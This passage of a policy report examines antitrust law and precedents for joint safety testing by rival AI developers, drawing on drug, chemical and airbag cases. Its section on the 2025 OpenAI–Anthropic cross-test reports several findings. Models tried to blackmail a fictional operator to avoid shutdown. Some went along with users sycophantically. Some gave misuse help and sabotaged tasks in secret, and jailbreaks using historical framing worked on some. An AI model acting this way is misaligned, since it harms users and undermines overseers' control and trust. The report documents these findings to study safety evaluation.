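The Cooperative Research Act covers much of what a forum does, including experiments, testing and the exchange of research results. Congress passed the first version in 1984, after firms complained that fear of lawsuits was holding back American technology. If developers notify both agencies of their venture within 90 days of signing, a plaintiff who wins can recover only the actual loss. In the example with ten million subscribers, that would be $120 million instead of $360 million.

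The Act has gaps, though. Felstead notes that it protects people who make or perform a contract, so informal cooperation may not qualify. It also excludes agreements that restrict what a member may sell, and exchanges about prices and costs that the research doesn't need. A 2004 amendment gave similar protection to organisations that write standards, but not to the firms that take part in them. A joint standards body could therefore be better protected than the developers who founded it.

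Felstead proposes amending the Act to let developers agree to limit output if the limit is demonstrably linked to reducing a risk and the process for agreeing on it is transparent, time-limited and reviewable. This would close the main gap, but someone would have to judge whether the danger was real and the delay long enough. An agency able to do that could probably set the delay itself.

Developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review of a plan, and the department answers that it doesn't intend to sue, that it does, or that it won't say. In 2000 it cleared a plan for energy companies to exchange information about cyber attacks, which is quite close to sharing vulnerabilities between AI developers. Felstead suspects that AI developers had not asked by 2025 because they feared the department would decline to say, leaving them with more uncertainty and perhaps an investigation.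 Even a favourable letter states only a present intention, and the department's Antitrust Division has had three heads in 2026. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that the acting head in April said his staff monitored collaboration between AI companies. He had been replaced by September.

According to the 2014 cybersecurity statement, companies were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns by sharing technical information about threats, such as attack signatures or defence methods. This assumed that they would not exchange prices, output or business plans. A commentary on the legal site Mondaq describes the statement as a useful template for reporting vulnerabilities in AI models, though not necessarily for talks about the pace of development or release dates. It adds that courts may find such guidance persuasive in private cases but do not have to follow it.

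In 2015 Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts exchanges of cyber threat information from the antitrust laws. The exemption may already cover information about an AI agent's attack on a computer network, but it doesn't cover advice on making a biological weapon. Congress originally set the Act to expire in September 2025 and let it lapse for some weeks that autumn, so a forum should check that it is still in force before relying on it.

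The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for AI. Felstead, who supports the idea, says it would cover exchanges of information or assistance meant to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk", but that the agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The draft would settle most doubts about incident reports and cross-testing, but it is much less clear that an agreement to delay a product counts as information or assistance.

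Felstead also mentions the Defense Production Act, which lets the president arrange voluntary agreements with industry for national defence. The Act gives firms a defence against antitrust claims over what they do to carry out such an agreement. This could help a forum on cyber attacks or biological weapons, but only if the government sponsored it.

The agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors would probably not have covered a forum of the largest developers. They had "safety zones" for groups with no more than 20 per cent of a market, or for research where at least three independent efforts remained outside the group. If five of the six leading developers joined a forum, only one would remain outside. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and Felstead reports that Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. Felstead wants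 the agencies to write new guidelines that specify which safety work is lawful.

The agencies began to consider a replacement in February 2026, and the FTC asked, among other things, whether companies needed guidance on sharing data. The Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026) announced a new comment deadline of 21 May. By early December the agencies had apparently published no antitrust guidance on AI safety. On 3 December the Justice Department issued guidance on a different subject, companies' AI compliance programmes. STL.News's *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging a company's own controls.

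### The dispute over a waiver

In a September essay on slowing down AI, Amodei wrote that the government need not take part in safety talks between developers but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman of OpenAI replied publicly that his company saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

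OpenAI was also asking for regulation. Three days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements. Such requirements would solve part of the problem, since developers that wait because the law requires it don't need a waiver from competition law.

Ferguson said of companies that wanted both, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," in remarks quoted by Mondaq. He meant that rules only large firms can afford, combined with permission to cooperate, would protect those firms from new competitors. The cartel accusation by the head of Cohere was a similar complaint. Months of laboratory trials are a small expense for Google but may be prohibitive for a firm of Cohere's size. That is a reason to let smaller firms into a forum and to match the cost of testing to the danger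 of the model, but it doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary.

Stanley Woodward, who was running the Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. He said that any developer with a concern "would get a meeting", and pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, thought legitimate work on safety and security needed no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Miller, a lawyer in private practice, likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

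The two sides were partly talking about different activities. Kanter was defending joint safety work, while AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is far more than a waiver for conversations, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics doubt the companies' motives, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

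Amodei's request for a waiver also has a practical weakness. A Justice Department letter promising not to sue over talks about pace wouldn't stop states or customers from suing, and only Congress can create a new exemption.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether existing law could handle an agreement to slow or coordinate the rollout of new AI capabilities, or whether firms needed an exemption or guidance. It published their answers on 17 November in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents opposed an exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would help. One recommended issuing business review letters promptly, but warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards on the pretext of safety. Another thought that the *Professional Engineers* decision might prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety against lost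 competition at all.

The Chamber chose the panel and gives no breakdown of the answers, so the survey is only a rough guide to expert opinion. But it suggests that asking for guidance would meet less resistance than asking for an exemption. Guidance would probably be enough for a forum that wants to share test methods and vulnerabilities.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, without waiting for the agencies, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to the companies asking Congress,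 the White House or an agency for regulation.

Huamani reports that the complaint dates most of the companies' alleged coordination to 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly replied to Amodei that they agreed with him. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers lose if the main AI rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would if they competed.

The subscribers will have to show that these statements were an agreement and not four similar opinions. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, similar behavior by competitors isn't enough. The public replies help the subscribers because each company knew what the others had said. But the statements set no date, no limit on training and no penalty, and a company that supports a slower pace in general hasn't promised to delay any particular product. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra,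 but it can cite the model's failure to meet its safety standards. The claim looks weak on the public evidence, though private messages between the companies could change that.

The case was still at an early stage in November. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reported that SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration, which the subscribers opposed. On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported that the judge had refused to separate the company from the case. That decision did not settle whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

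## Joint safety testing in medicines, chemicals and cars

Drug, chemical and car companies have each worked with competitors on safety tests, and in each industry a regulator kept the final decision. Carmakers have also got into legal trouble for agreeing to hold back cleaner technology.

### Kidney markers for new medicines

At least a third of the compounds that drug companies start to develop fail because they damage organs, according to a press release from the journal Nature Biotechnology. The sooner a company detects the damage, the less it spends on a drug it will have to abandon. Standard blood tests can miss early harm to the kidneys, and a company that finds a better test still has to persuade regulators to accept the results.

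The Critical Path Institute, a non-profit that supports research with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), organised the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium so that drug companies could work on safety tests together. Scientists from 16 companies belonged to it, according to Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results When Assessing*. Researchers at Merck and Novartis found molecules in urine that signal kidney damage, tested them, and gave their findings to the other members for further study. The consortium then submitted the results to the FDA and the European Medicines Agency, the first time a group of drug companies had jointly proposed new safety tests to regulators.

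The consortium had to show that each marker rises when a drug harms the kidneys and stays low otherwise. It used rats that had received either a compound known to damage kidneys or a control compound, and compared the markers with the damage visible in the kidney tissue. Suppose the tissue shows damage in 50 of 100 rats. If the standard blood test detects 25 of the 50 and a new marker detects 40, with five false alarms each, the new marker is better. The consortium repeated this comparison across the possible cut-off levels, so the result didn't depend on choosing a favorable one.

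In a letter of 14 April, FDA (2008) accepted seven markers as voluntary additions to the standard tests and tissue examination in rat studies. Some of the seven had outperformed the standard blood tests, but the consortium had tried them on only a limited number of compounds. The FDA didn't qualify any for routine patient monitoring, though it would discuss their use in clinical trials case by case. The European agency also accepted the seven markers for preclinical studies that year.

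Extending the work from rats to people took another ten years. In July 2015 the consortium and a partner sent the FDA data on six markers for use in clinical trials. The FDA approved a six-marker panel in 2018 for healthy volunteers in the earliest stage of human trials, according to *The Current State of the Art in Acute Kidney Injury*. The panel included only three of the original seven markers.

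Regulators accept only a minority of the submissions they receive. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* counts 77 procedures on markers at the European agency between 2008 and 2020, and the agency qualified a marker in nine of them. The failure rate was below 88 per cent, because some applicants had asked only for advice, but the count still suggests that the kidney markers were an unusually successful case.

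The consortium met the five conditions fairly well. The FDA could accept the markers for fewer uses than companies might want, and it did. Everyone agreed to check the markers by examining tissue. Merck and Novartis disclosed their findings first, which reassured the others, and they didn't have to reveal anything about the drugs they hoped to sell. Agreement was also easy because the markers were optional. No company had to abandon a drug because of a marker it distrusted, so the case is weak evidence that rivals could agree on a threshold that stops a product.

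### Voluntary agreements on testing chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 lets the EPA issue test rules that require manufacturers to test a chemical at their own expense. The agency must first find that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or that companies make a lot of it and substantial amounts reach people or the environment. It must also find that existing data are insufficient and that testing is necessary. A committee of government scientists designates priority chemicals, and the EPA then has 12 months to start writing a rule or publish its reasons for not doing so.

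In late 1981 the EPA began accepting voluntary agreements instead. It held public meetings 10 and 16 weeks after a chemical's designation, and announced at the second whether it thought the chemical needed testing. If so, agency scientists and the manufacturers had until week 24 to reach a preliminary agreement on a testing programme. The EPA then published the plan and invited comments before making a final decision.

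EPA officials told the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that an agreement could get testing started within 18 months. A test rule took at least two and a half to three years. The main weakness of agreements, according to GAO's *EPA Implementation Of Selected Aspects Of The Toxic Substances Control Act* (1982), was that the EPA couldn't penalise a company for breaking one. Officials expected companies to comply because the industry supported the idea, and said they could still write a test rule if a company didn't.

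The GAO thought the agreements were lawful, but a federal judge in New York disagreed two years later. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA together with a labour organisation. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1984), the EPA argued that it didn't need rules for four of the chemicals because the agreements would supply the data. Judge Kevin Duffy answered that the agency wouldn't have negotiated for tests it thought unnecessary, and that the Act required it to obtain necessary tests by rule.

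Duffy also pointed out that the agreements bypassed protections that came with a rule, such as penalties, court review and the right of citizens to sue. He doubted that Congress had intended the results so far. In more than seven years, the committee had designated 73 chemicals, and the EPA had not completed any test rules. This also undermined the officials' argument to the GAO, because a company had little reason to fear a rule when the agency had never finished one.

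The ruling left plenty of room for a forum. Duffy thought that negotiating test protocols with industry was preferable to "blind, often impractical, bureaucratic blundering", provided the EPA then put the results into a rule. The NRDC didn't object to that. His decision rested on the wording of one Act, so it wouldn't prevent an agency with no duty to make rules from relying on voluntary tests. But a forum advising an agency that has this duty can't assume that an agreement will replace a rule.

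### Agreements with penalties

In 1986, after consulting the NRDC and the chemical manufacturers' association, the EPA replaced the voluntary agreements with enforceable ones. *§ 790.2 Applicability* (2020) in the Code of Federal Regulations reserves enforceable agreements for cases where the agency, the affected companies and interested members of the public agree on the need for testing and its scope. A company that breaks such an agreement violates the Act. Because the companies consent, the EPA can skip the findings about risk and exposure that a rule would require.

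These agreements can bind direct competitors. Dow, Occidental, PPG Industries, Formosa Plastics and several others jointly agreed to test ethylene dichloride, as the EPA's *1,2-Ethylene Dichloride; Final Enforceable Consent Agreement and Testing Consent Order* (2003) records. The EPA announced that it had completed its review of the programme in July 2009.

Penalties solved the problem of trust, but negotiations were still slow. The EPA had planned for 50 weeks from designation to signature. The average was about two years, and many negotiations ended without an agreement or never formally ended, according to EPA's *Amendments to Enforceable Consent Agreement Procedural Rules* (2010). The agency used the agreements less and less, though it still needed as much data and wasn't issuing more test rules to compensate.

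The EPA thought it had often started negotiations too early. Under the 1986 procedure, it could invite companies to negotiate before anybody had proposed a workable set of tests. It now wanted a written proposal first, and would open talks only if it thought they were likely to succeed. It also set a date on which talks would end unless it extended them. The final version appeared unchanged in the Federal Register (2010) that September, after the industry association submitted the only comment, in support. After 24 years of practice, the EPA had in effect reached the same conclusions as Harter about ripeness and deadlines.

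The testing programme produced very little in its early years. The GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found complete test data for six of the more than 60,000 chemicals in the EPA's inventory. A year later the GAO reported that the EPA had received results on 22 chemicals since 1976 and had assessed 13 of them. These counts cover the whole programme, so they can't show whether agreements did better or worse than rules.

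### The chemicals that nobody sponsored

In late 1998 the EPA tried a much larger voluntary programme, the High Production Volume Challenge. It covered chemicals made in or imported into the United States in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. The agency designed it with the manufacturers' association and Environmental Defense, an advocacy group. A company could sponsor a chemical, which meant summarising the existing data on its hazards, publishing a plan for filling the gaps, and submitting a final data set by the end of 2004.

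In *High Hopes, Low Marks*, Denison (2007) counted what companies and the EPA had done by July 2007. He worked for Environmental Defense, which had helped create the programme and was by then one of its critics, but most of his counts are easy to check against the public submissions.

| Status in July 2007 | Chemicals |
|---|---|
| On the original list | 2,782 |
| Exempted or removed by the EPA | 425 |
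| Sponsored by governments | 193 |
| Sponsored by companies | 1,899 |
| Of these, with at least a first submission | 1,515 |
| Of these, with a final submission | 959 |
| Not sponsored by anyone ("orphans") | 265 |
| Orphans that the EPA had ordered companies to test | 16 |

Companies had volunteered for 88 per cent of the 2,164 chemicals left for them to sponsor, but two and a half years after the deadline they had finished only about half of what they had promised. The EPA's *Voluntary Chemical Sponsorships* gives a larger total of over 2,200 sponsored chemicals, probably because it includes some that were not on the original list, of which Denison counted 373.

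The quality of the work was also uneven. Companies could use old studies, computer estimates, or data from similar chemicals instead of running new tests, and they proposed new tests for fewer than 10 per cent of the missing or required data points. Of the submissions that the EPA or Environmental Defense reviewed, 83 per cent needed or might need more testing, according to at least one of the two. Companies revised some submissions in response, but they didn't have to, and the EPA fell behind with its reviews.

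Much depended on the EPA's promise to order tests for "orphans", the chemicals that nobody sponsored. The agency proposed its first rule, for 37 orphans, in December 2000. The final rule, issued in March 2006, covered 17, and the agency then dropped one of them. A company that refused to sponsor a chemical therefore had about a 6 per cent chance of facing a test rule within the first nine years. *No orphan left behind* (Denison and Tracy, 2012) reports that Environmental Defense was still supporting a proposed rule for the last 45 orphans in January 2012.

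The EPA was slow partly because the Act required evidence of risk or exposure before the agency could order tests, and it often lacked that evidence because nobody had tested the chemical. An agency regulating AI could face the same problem if a law let it order a safety test only after showing that a model was probably dangerous.

The programme used international test guidelines that were nearly 20 years old, so companies had little to argue about and technical maturity was not the obstacle. But, as Denison notes, the tests missed newer concerns, including whether a chemical interferes with hormones.

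### Side airbags

An airbag that protects people in a side crash can injure someone leaning against it when it inflates. In the 1990s, front airbags killed about 150 people who were too close or badly positioned. The crashes were so slow that most of these people would otherwise have had only minor or moderate injuries. In April 1999, as side airbags were beginning to spread, the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, petitioned the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require tests for this risk.

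NHTSA's head, Ricardo Martinez, asked the carmakers' two associations to write public standards first. He could credibly threaten a rule because the agency had issued one on head protection the previous August, according to NHTSA's *Regulatory, Research and Technological Developments*. He wanted the work to cover every type of side airbag, include different interest groups and finish soon.

The associations and the airbag suppliers asked the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety to lead the group because it was independent of both industries. Engineers from Ford, General Motors, Toyota, BMW, Volkswagen and other carmakers took part, as did suppliers such as Autoliv and Takata. NHTSA and its Canadian counterpart attended and contributed data, and lawyers came to some meetings to advise on antitrust. In June 2000, the carmakers' association invited outside criticism of a draft, according to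 The Auto Channel's *Alliance Supports Side Air Bag Testing Enhancements* (2000). The group finished in August, 13 months after its first meeting.

*Recommended Procedures for Evaluating Occupant Injury Risk from Deploying Side Airbags* (revised edition, 2003), by the Side Airbag Out-of-Position Injury Technical Working Group, describes the method. Testers place a dummy the size of a three-year-old, a six-year-old or a small woman in a dangerous position, for example lying on the seat with its head on the armrest. They inflate the airbag and measure the forces on the head, neck and chest. The group replaced two positions from an earlier international draft because Canadian tests had shown that they could be more realistic.

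The group set most limits at about a 5 per cent risk of severe injury, or serious injury for the neck, to a person already in the dangerous position. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 side airbags inflate, and in 100 of the cars someone is lying in the dummy's position. If the airbags were exactly at the head limit, about five of those 100 people would suffer severe head injuries, and the other 9,900 cars would add few such injuries.

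Its members disagreed about how far to trust some of the limits, because scientists understood certain injuries better than others, so they made two lists. Manufacturers were to design new airbags to meet the limits on the first list, which most members thought had strong scientific support. They were to consider the limits on the second list and meet them where feasible, but didn't have to give up a good airbag because of them. AI developers could sort their thresholds the same way. A score on a well-checked knowledge test might go on the first list, and a measure of how an agent behaves over several weeks on the second.

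Suppliers pointed out that the easiest way to pass was to make the airbag less powerful, which might also make it protect people less well in a serious crash. Nobody was testing how much protection the new designs lost, and the group had decided that measuring protection was outside its task. Similarly, an AI model that refused every question about viruses would pass a misuse test, but it wouldn't help doctors who need to ask about them.

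The group also set no timetable and didn't require anyone to publish which cars complied. Its members expected all new side airbags to follow the procedures, and the suppliers' association promised to "meet or exceed" them, according to The Auto Channel's *Air Bag Industry Commits to New Side Bag Test Procedures* (2000). But rivals and car buyers couldn't tell from the agreement itself whether the airbags did so.

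NHTSA could check the group's work because it could buy the cars. The agency evaluated the procedures for the two child dummies and designed additional tests to cover what it thought they missed. It also kept testing production cars using the group's positions. Years later there was still no binding federal standard for this risk, so the agency could measure how cars performed but could not fail one for exceeding the group's limits.

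There is less evidence on injuries. When the group was working, NHTSA had investigated 37 crashes involving side airbags and attributed no deaths to the airbags. An airbag seemed to have caused one serious injury, to a 76-year-old driver, though investigators were still discussing the case. These cars predated the new procedures, so their fairly good record is little help in judging whether the procedures worked. To show that the procedures prevented injuries, researchers would have to compare similar crashes in cars designed before and after August 2000. They would need a very large number of crashes because serious injuries from side airbags were so rare.

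### The cases side by side

| | Kidney markers | Enforceable chemical agreements | High-volume chemicals | Side airbags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | A non-profit | The EPA | The EPA, with industry and an environmental group | Industry associations, with an insurers' institute as chair |
| What rivals shared | Markers and results from rats | A testing programme for one chemical | Hazard data, mostly old | Test methods, injury limits and crash data |
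| Use by the regulator | Qualified seven markers for limited use | Used the data, but signed fewer agreements over time | Published the data and began to review them | Tested cars with the method and added to it |
| Retained authority | Strong | Strong on paper, slow in practice | Strong on paper, rarely used | Strong |
| Ripeness | High | Often low when talks began | Mature tests, little urgency | High, with some doubtful measures |
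| Mutual commitment | Two firms disclosed first | Legal penalties | Public promises without penalties | Public promises without a timetable |
| Room to negotiate | Wide, because use was optional | Often too narrow for a deal | Wide, because old data counted | Wide, because new designs could pass |
| Lawful cooperation | Limited to test methods | Under EPA supervision | Limited to published hazard data | Lawyers attended some meetings |

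All four programmes achieved some uptake, since a regulator used what the companies produced, but none has good evidence of an effect on people's health. The table also does not show that legal penalties are enough by themselves, because the agreements with the firmest penalties took about two years each to negotiate. The airbag group had no penalties and finished in 13 months. Its members knew that NHTSA could write a rule, and most of them probably wanted to avoid another scandal like the one over front airbags.

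The chemical programmes fit the argument that firms contribute when they expect the agency to act anyway. But companies sponsored most of the high-volume chemicals even though the EPA's threat was weak, so reputation must have mattered too. It seems to have been enough to get companies to sign up, but not to get many of them to finish.

In these cases, rivals agreed on how to measure harm or who would pay to measure it, and each company or its regulator decided what to do about the result. Rivals did not promise each other to keep a product off the market in any of them. The cases therefore suggest that an AI forum could do its easier tasks, but they provide almost no evidence about the hardest one, agreeing to delay releases.

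### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A chemical has the same structure ten years after a test, and an airbag stays as the factory built it. But a developer can retrain an AI model after the test, give it new tools or loosen its safeguards, and customers can connect it to software the testers never saw. A test result for a model should therefore come with a list of the changes that would invalidate it.

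Toxicologists and crash engineers could also check their tests against harm that everyone recognised. Damaged kidney tissue is visible under a microscope, and researchers had already linked forces on a dummy's head to injuries in people. The airbag group could choose a 5 per cent risk because of that work. No comparable research links a score on 200 virology questions to the chance that somebody makes a biological weapon, and such research would be hard to do because there are very few cases to study. Computer attacks are easier to measure, because testers can see whether an agent broke into a system. But a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

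The older industries had more time than AI developers have. The airbag group worked fast for an older industry but still needed 13 months, and an AI developer may release several models in that time. A forum that took as long as the kidney consortium did to get from rats to human volunteers would be writing tests for systems that nobody can describe yet. But AI testers can copy a model and repeat a test thousands of times, whereas a carmaker has to replace the airbag after each trial. A forum could therefore revise a flawed test in weeks if its members wanted to.

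AI differs most from these industries in its regulators' powers. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, and NHTSA can set binding standards and order recalls. A drug company that ignores the FDA's view of its tests may be unable to sell the drug, so it has a strong reason to help get better tests accepted. Among the agencies that AI developers deal with, only the European Commission's AI Office has powers of this kind, and it has hardly used them. The American testing center has less power than the EPA had over its orphan chemicals, because the EPA could eventually order a test.

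## What AI developers have done together so far

Since 2023, AI developers have tried several activities that a forum could carry out, but nearly always without an agency that could accept or reject the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models and published the results. Six firms support the Frontier Model Forum, which writes guidance and helps its members warn one another. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body.

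### The 2025 cross-test

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Customers could already use all six models. Each firm also reported its own models' results for comparison.

The testers accessed the models through an API, the interface that lets a customer's software send queries to a model. Both firms relaxed some safeguards outside the models, such as filters that might have blocked test questions. An ordinary customer would therefore have found it harder to get the same harmful answers.

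The firms did not write a common test. OpenAI checked whether a model keeps to its standing instructions, such as an instruction to protect a password, when a user tries to persuade it to break them. The Claude models did about as well as o3, or slightly better. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it normally refuses. For instance, asking about a harmful activity as though it were history worked better on the Claude models than on o3. In simulated tasks where a model could deceive people or cheat, o3 and Sonnet 4 misbehaved least often.

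OpenAI also asked factual questions without letting the models search the web. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and gave more false answers. Which behaviour is better depends on how bad a false answer is. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, one model declines 70 and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while another declines 10 and gets 45 right and 45 wrong. If a correct answer earns one point and a false answer loses half a point, the second model scores higher, with 22.5 against 7.5. If a false answer loses two points, the first model scores higher, with −15 against −45. A forum would have to agree on the penalty for false answers before it could rank the two models.

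Anthropic had an AI agent hold long simulated conversations with each model to look for bad behaviour, and added scenarios its researchers built by hand. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed help to simulated users who asked about making drugs or biological weapons, or planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, and some eventually went along with simulated users who seemed delusional. When the researchers gave the models a strong reason and a clear opportunity, all of them at least sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator to avoid being shut down.

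In another of Anthropic's tests, a model had to complete an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. The Claude models succeeded most often, but Anthropic attributed this to their greater skill at long tasks in general. After accounting for that skill, Anthropic found that o4-mini was relatively good at sabotage. A forum that compared only raw success rates could mistake a capable model for a badly behaved one.

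Both firms warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. Each knew its own models much better than its rival's and had different access to the two. Many of the scenarios were artificial, so the blackmail result shows that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would in real use.

Anthropic's finding about o3 and o4-mini is probably the most credible, because the company had no commercial reason to publish it. Readers also learned things about the Claude models that OpenAI tested with its own methods, even if both firms gained from looking open and neither result was bad enough to lose many customers.

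The exchange required little trust because the models were already public, the work took months rather than years, and each firm could have held back its report if the other did. A commercial dispute did not stop it either. Shortly before the reports came out, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's technical staff of breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said OpenAI could still have access for safety testing. This fits the earlier argument that two developers are enough for cross-testing, even if they agree on little else.

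OpenAI and Anthropic both took part and agreed to test each other's models and publish the results, but they did not agree on a method. The arrangement included no agency to receive the results. It is hard to say whether the tests made any model safer. OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it had released nearly three weeks before the reports, did better on sycophancy, false answers and misuse. But the company was working on these problems anyway, so the improvement can't be credited to Anthropic's testers. A more definite result came in October 2025, when Anthropic released Petri, an automated tool for the same kind of simulated audit, as free software, so any rival or agency can now run similar tests without asking Anthropic.

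### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and all six have a seat on its board. According to the forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, a firm that wants to join must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a documented record of safety work, and clearly intends to contribute. Requiring a good record makes meetings more productive, but it can exclude the careless developers whose tests most need improvement.

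The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six firms had split the $3 million equally, each would have paid $500,000, which is trivial for companies of their size. Even the US government's small testing center gets more than three times as much as the Forum. The firms also contribute staff time, which these figures probably leave out.

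The Forum's staff and members mostly produce guidance. Besides their work on biological and cyber thresholds, they have drafted a three-tier scheme for sharing the results of biological tests. Developers would publish some information, give some only to trusted experts, and keep the rest private. A forum that shares results needs rules like these, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a virus could help an attacker. The scheme is still preliminary, and each firm decides whether to follow it.

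The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund for outside research that its founding members set up in late 2023 with several philanthropic donors. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and a second round in November 2025 gave more than $5.2 million to 11. One grant supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used this test in the model reports compared at the start. Another recipient wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, which it would release only after a review of whether publishing them was dangerous.

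The virology test seems to be the best example of useful work that came out of the Forum's network. Rival firms voluntarily used the same questions, which outside experts had written and checked. But the firms reported their scores differently, so using the same questions was not enough to make their results comparable.

### What members tell each other

In March 2025 the members signed an information-sharing agreement that they describe as the first of its kind. It covers vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak; threats, such as a group trying to steal a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with a chemical weapon or to act on its own. The last category is the most sensitive, because telling rivals about a dangerous new ability also reveals how far a firm's research has got.

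Outsiders can verify that the agreement exists and what it covers. The annual report leaves out how many warnings members exchanged, how quickly they sent them, and what anyone did in response. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists two later publications: a progress update of 16 February 2026 on sharing threats and vulnerabilities, and an issue brief of 12 May on incident reporting and response.

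Counting the warnings would help only a little, because nobody outside a firm knows how many it could have sent. Suppose each of the six members finds ten serious flaws in a year and reports four. The Forum could truthfully announce 24 warnings, which would probably impress readers, even though the members had left 36 flaws unreported. An auditor could check for unreported flaws by comparing a firm's internal incident log with the warnings it sent, without publishing either. Embedded evaluators may be able to do this if firms let them see the log.

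The Forum aims to share information with government and civil society as well as within the industry, but only the member firms signed the 2025 agreement. A government agency could learn of a danger from a member firm or from the Forum's publications, but the agreement gives it no right to receive every warning. The Forum has no retained authority in the sense used here, because its members decide both what to recommend and whether to follow it.

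Sharing technical warnings carries little risk under competition law, and a proposed change in the law may reduce that risk further. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026), a defence bill included a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff to create a limited antitrust exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. The exemption overlaps with much of the members' agreement, but it might not protect a warning that a model had started to deceive its developers, unless the deception was part of a cyberattack.

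### The proposed contract for cross-testing

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a contract to test each other's models again. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) relays a report by The Information that each firm would get API access to the other's commercial models and look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. Neither would keep the other's data afterwards. The agreement would be legally binding, but on 22 September it was not complete and its terms could still change. It is unclear whether the firms have signed it since.

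Paying customers already have API access, but the 2025 dispute suggests why the firms might also want a testing contract. Testers who rely on ordinary customer terms can lose their access over an unrelated matter, or find that the terms forbid use by a competitor. With a contract, a firm that stopped the testing early would be breaking a legal promise.

As reported, though, the contract would allow each firm to test but may not require either to run tests, publish its findings, or fix flaws in its own model. If it requires none of these, both firms could comply without learning anything. The reported terms also leave unclear whether the firms would relax their safeguards as they did in 2025. With the safeguards on, testers would learn more about what customers can get from the product and less about the underlying model.

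The rule against keeping data is meant to stop developers from training their own models on a rival's answers, but it also makes findings harder to check. Suppose OpenAI's testers judge that 30 of their 1,000 conversations with a Claude model contain dangerous help, then delete all the conversations. If Anthropic disputes 20 of the 30, nobody else can decide who is right. A neutral party could keep a sealed copy for such disputes. An agency would need something like this before it could rely on the results.

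Testing only commercial models lowers the legal risk, but it starts too late to prevent a release. It would not have covered the models that did the most damage in July 2026, when OpenAI was still testing them. Such cross-testing complements inside access for outside evaluators, who can examine models before release but may never have built one.

### From a federal regulator to an industry body

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI began as a different idea. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (July 2026) compared what the heads of leading AI companies wanted from the government. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, patterned on the one that regulates aviation, that could block model releases from its first day. Both proposals would cover only a small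 class of very powerful models.

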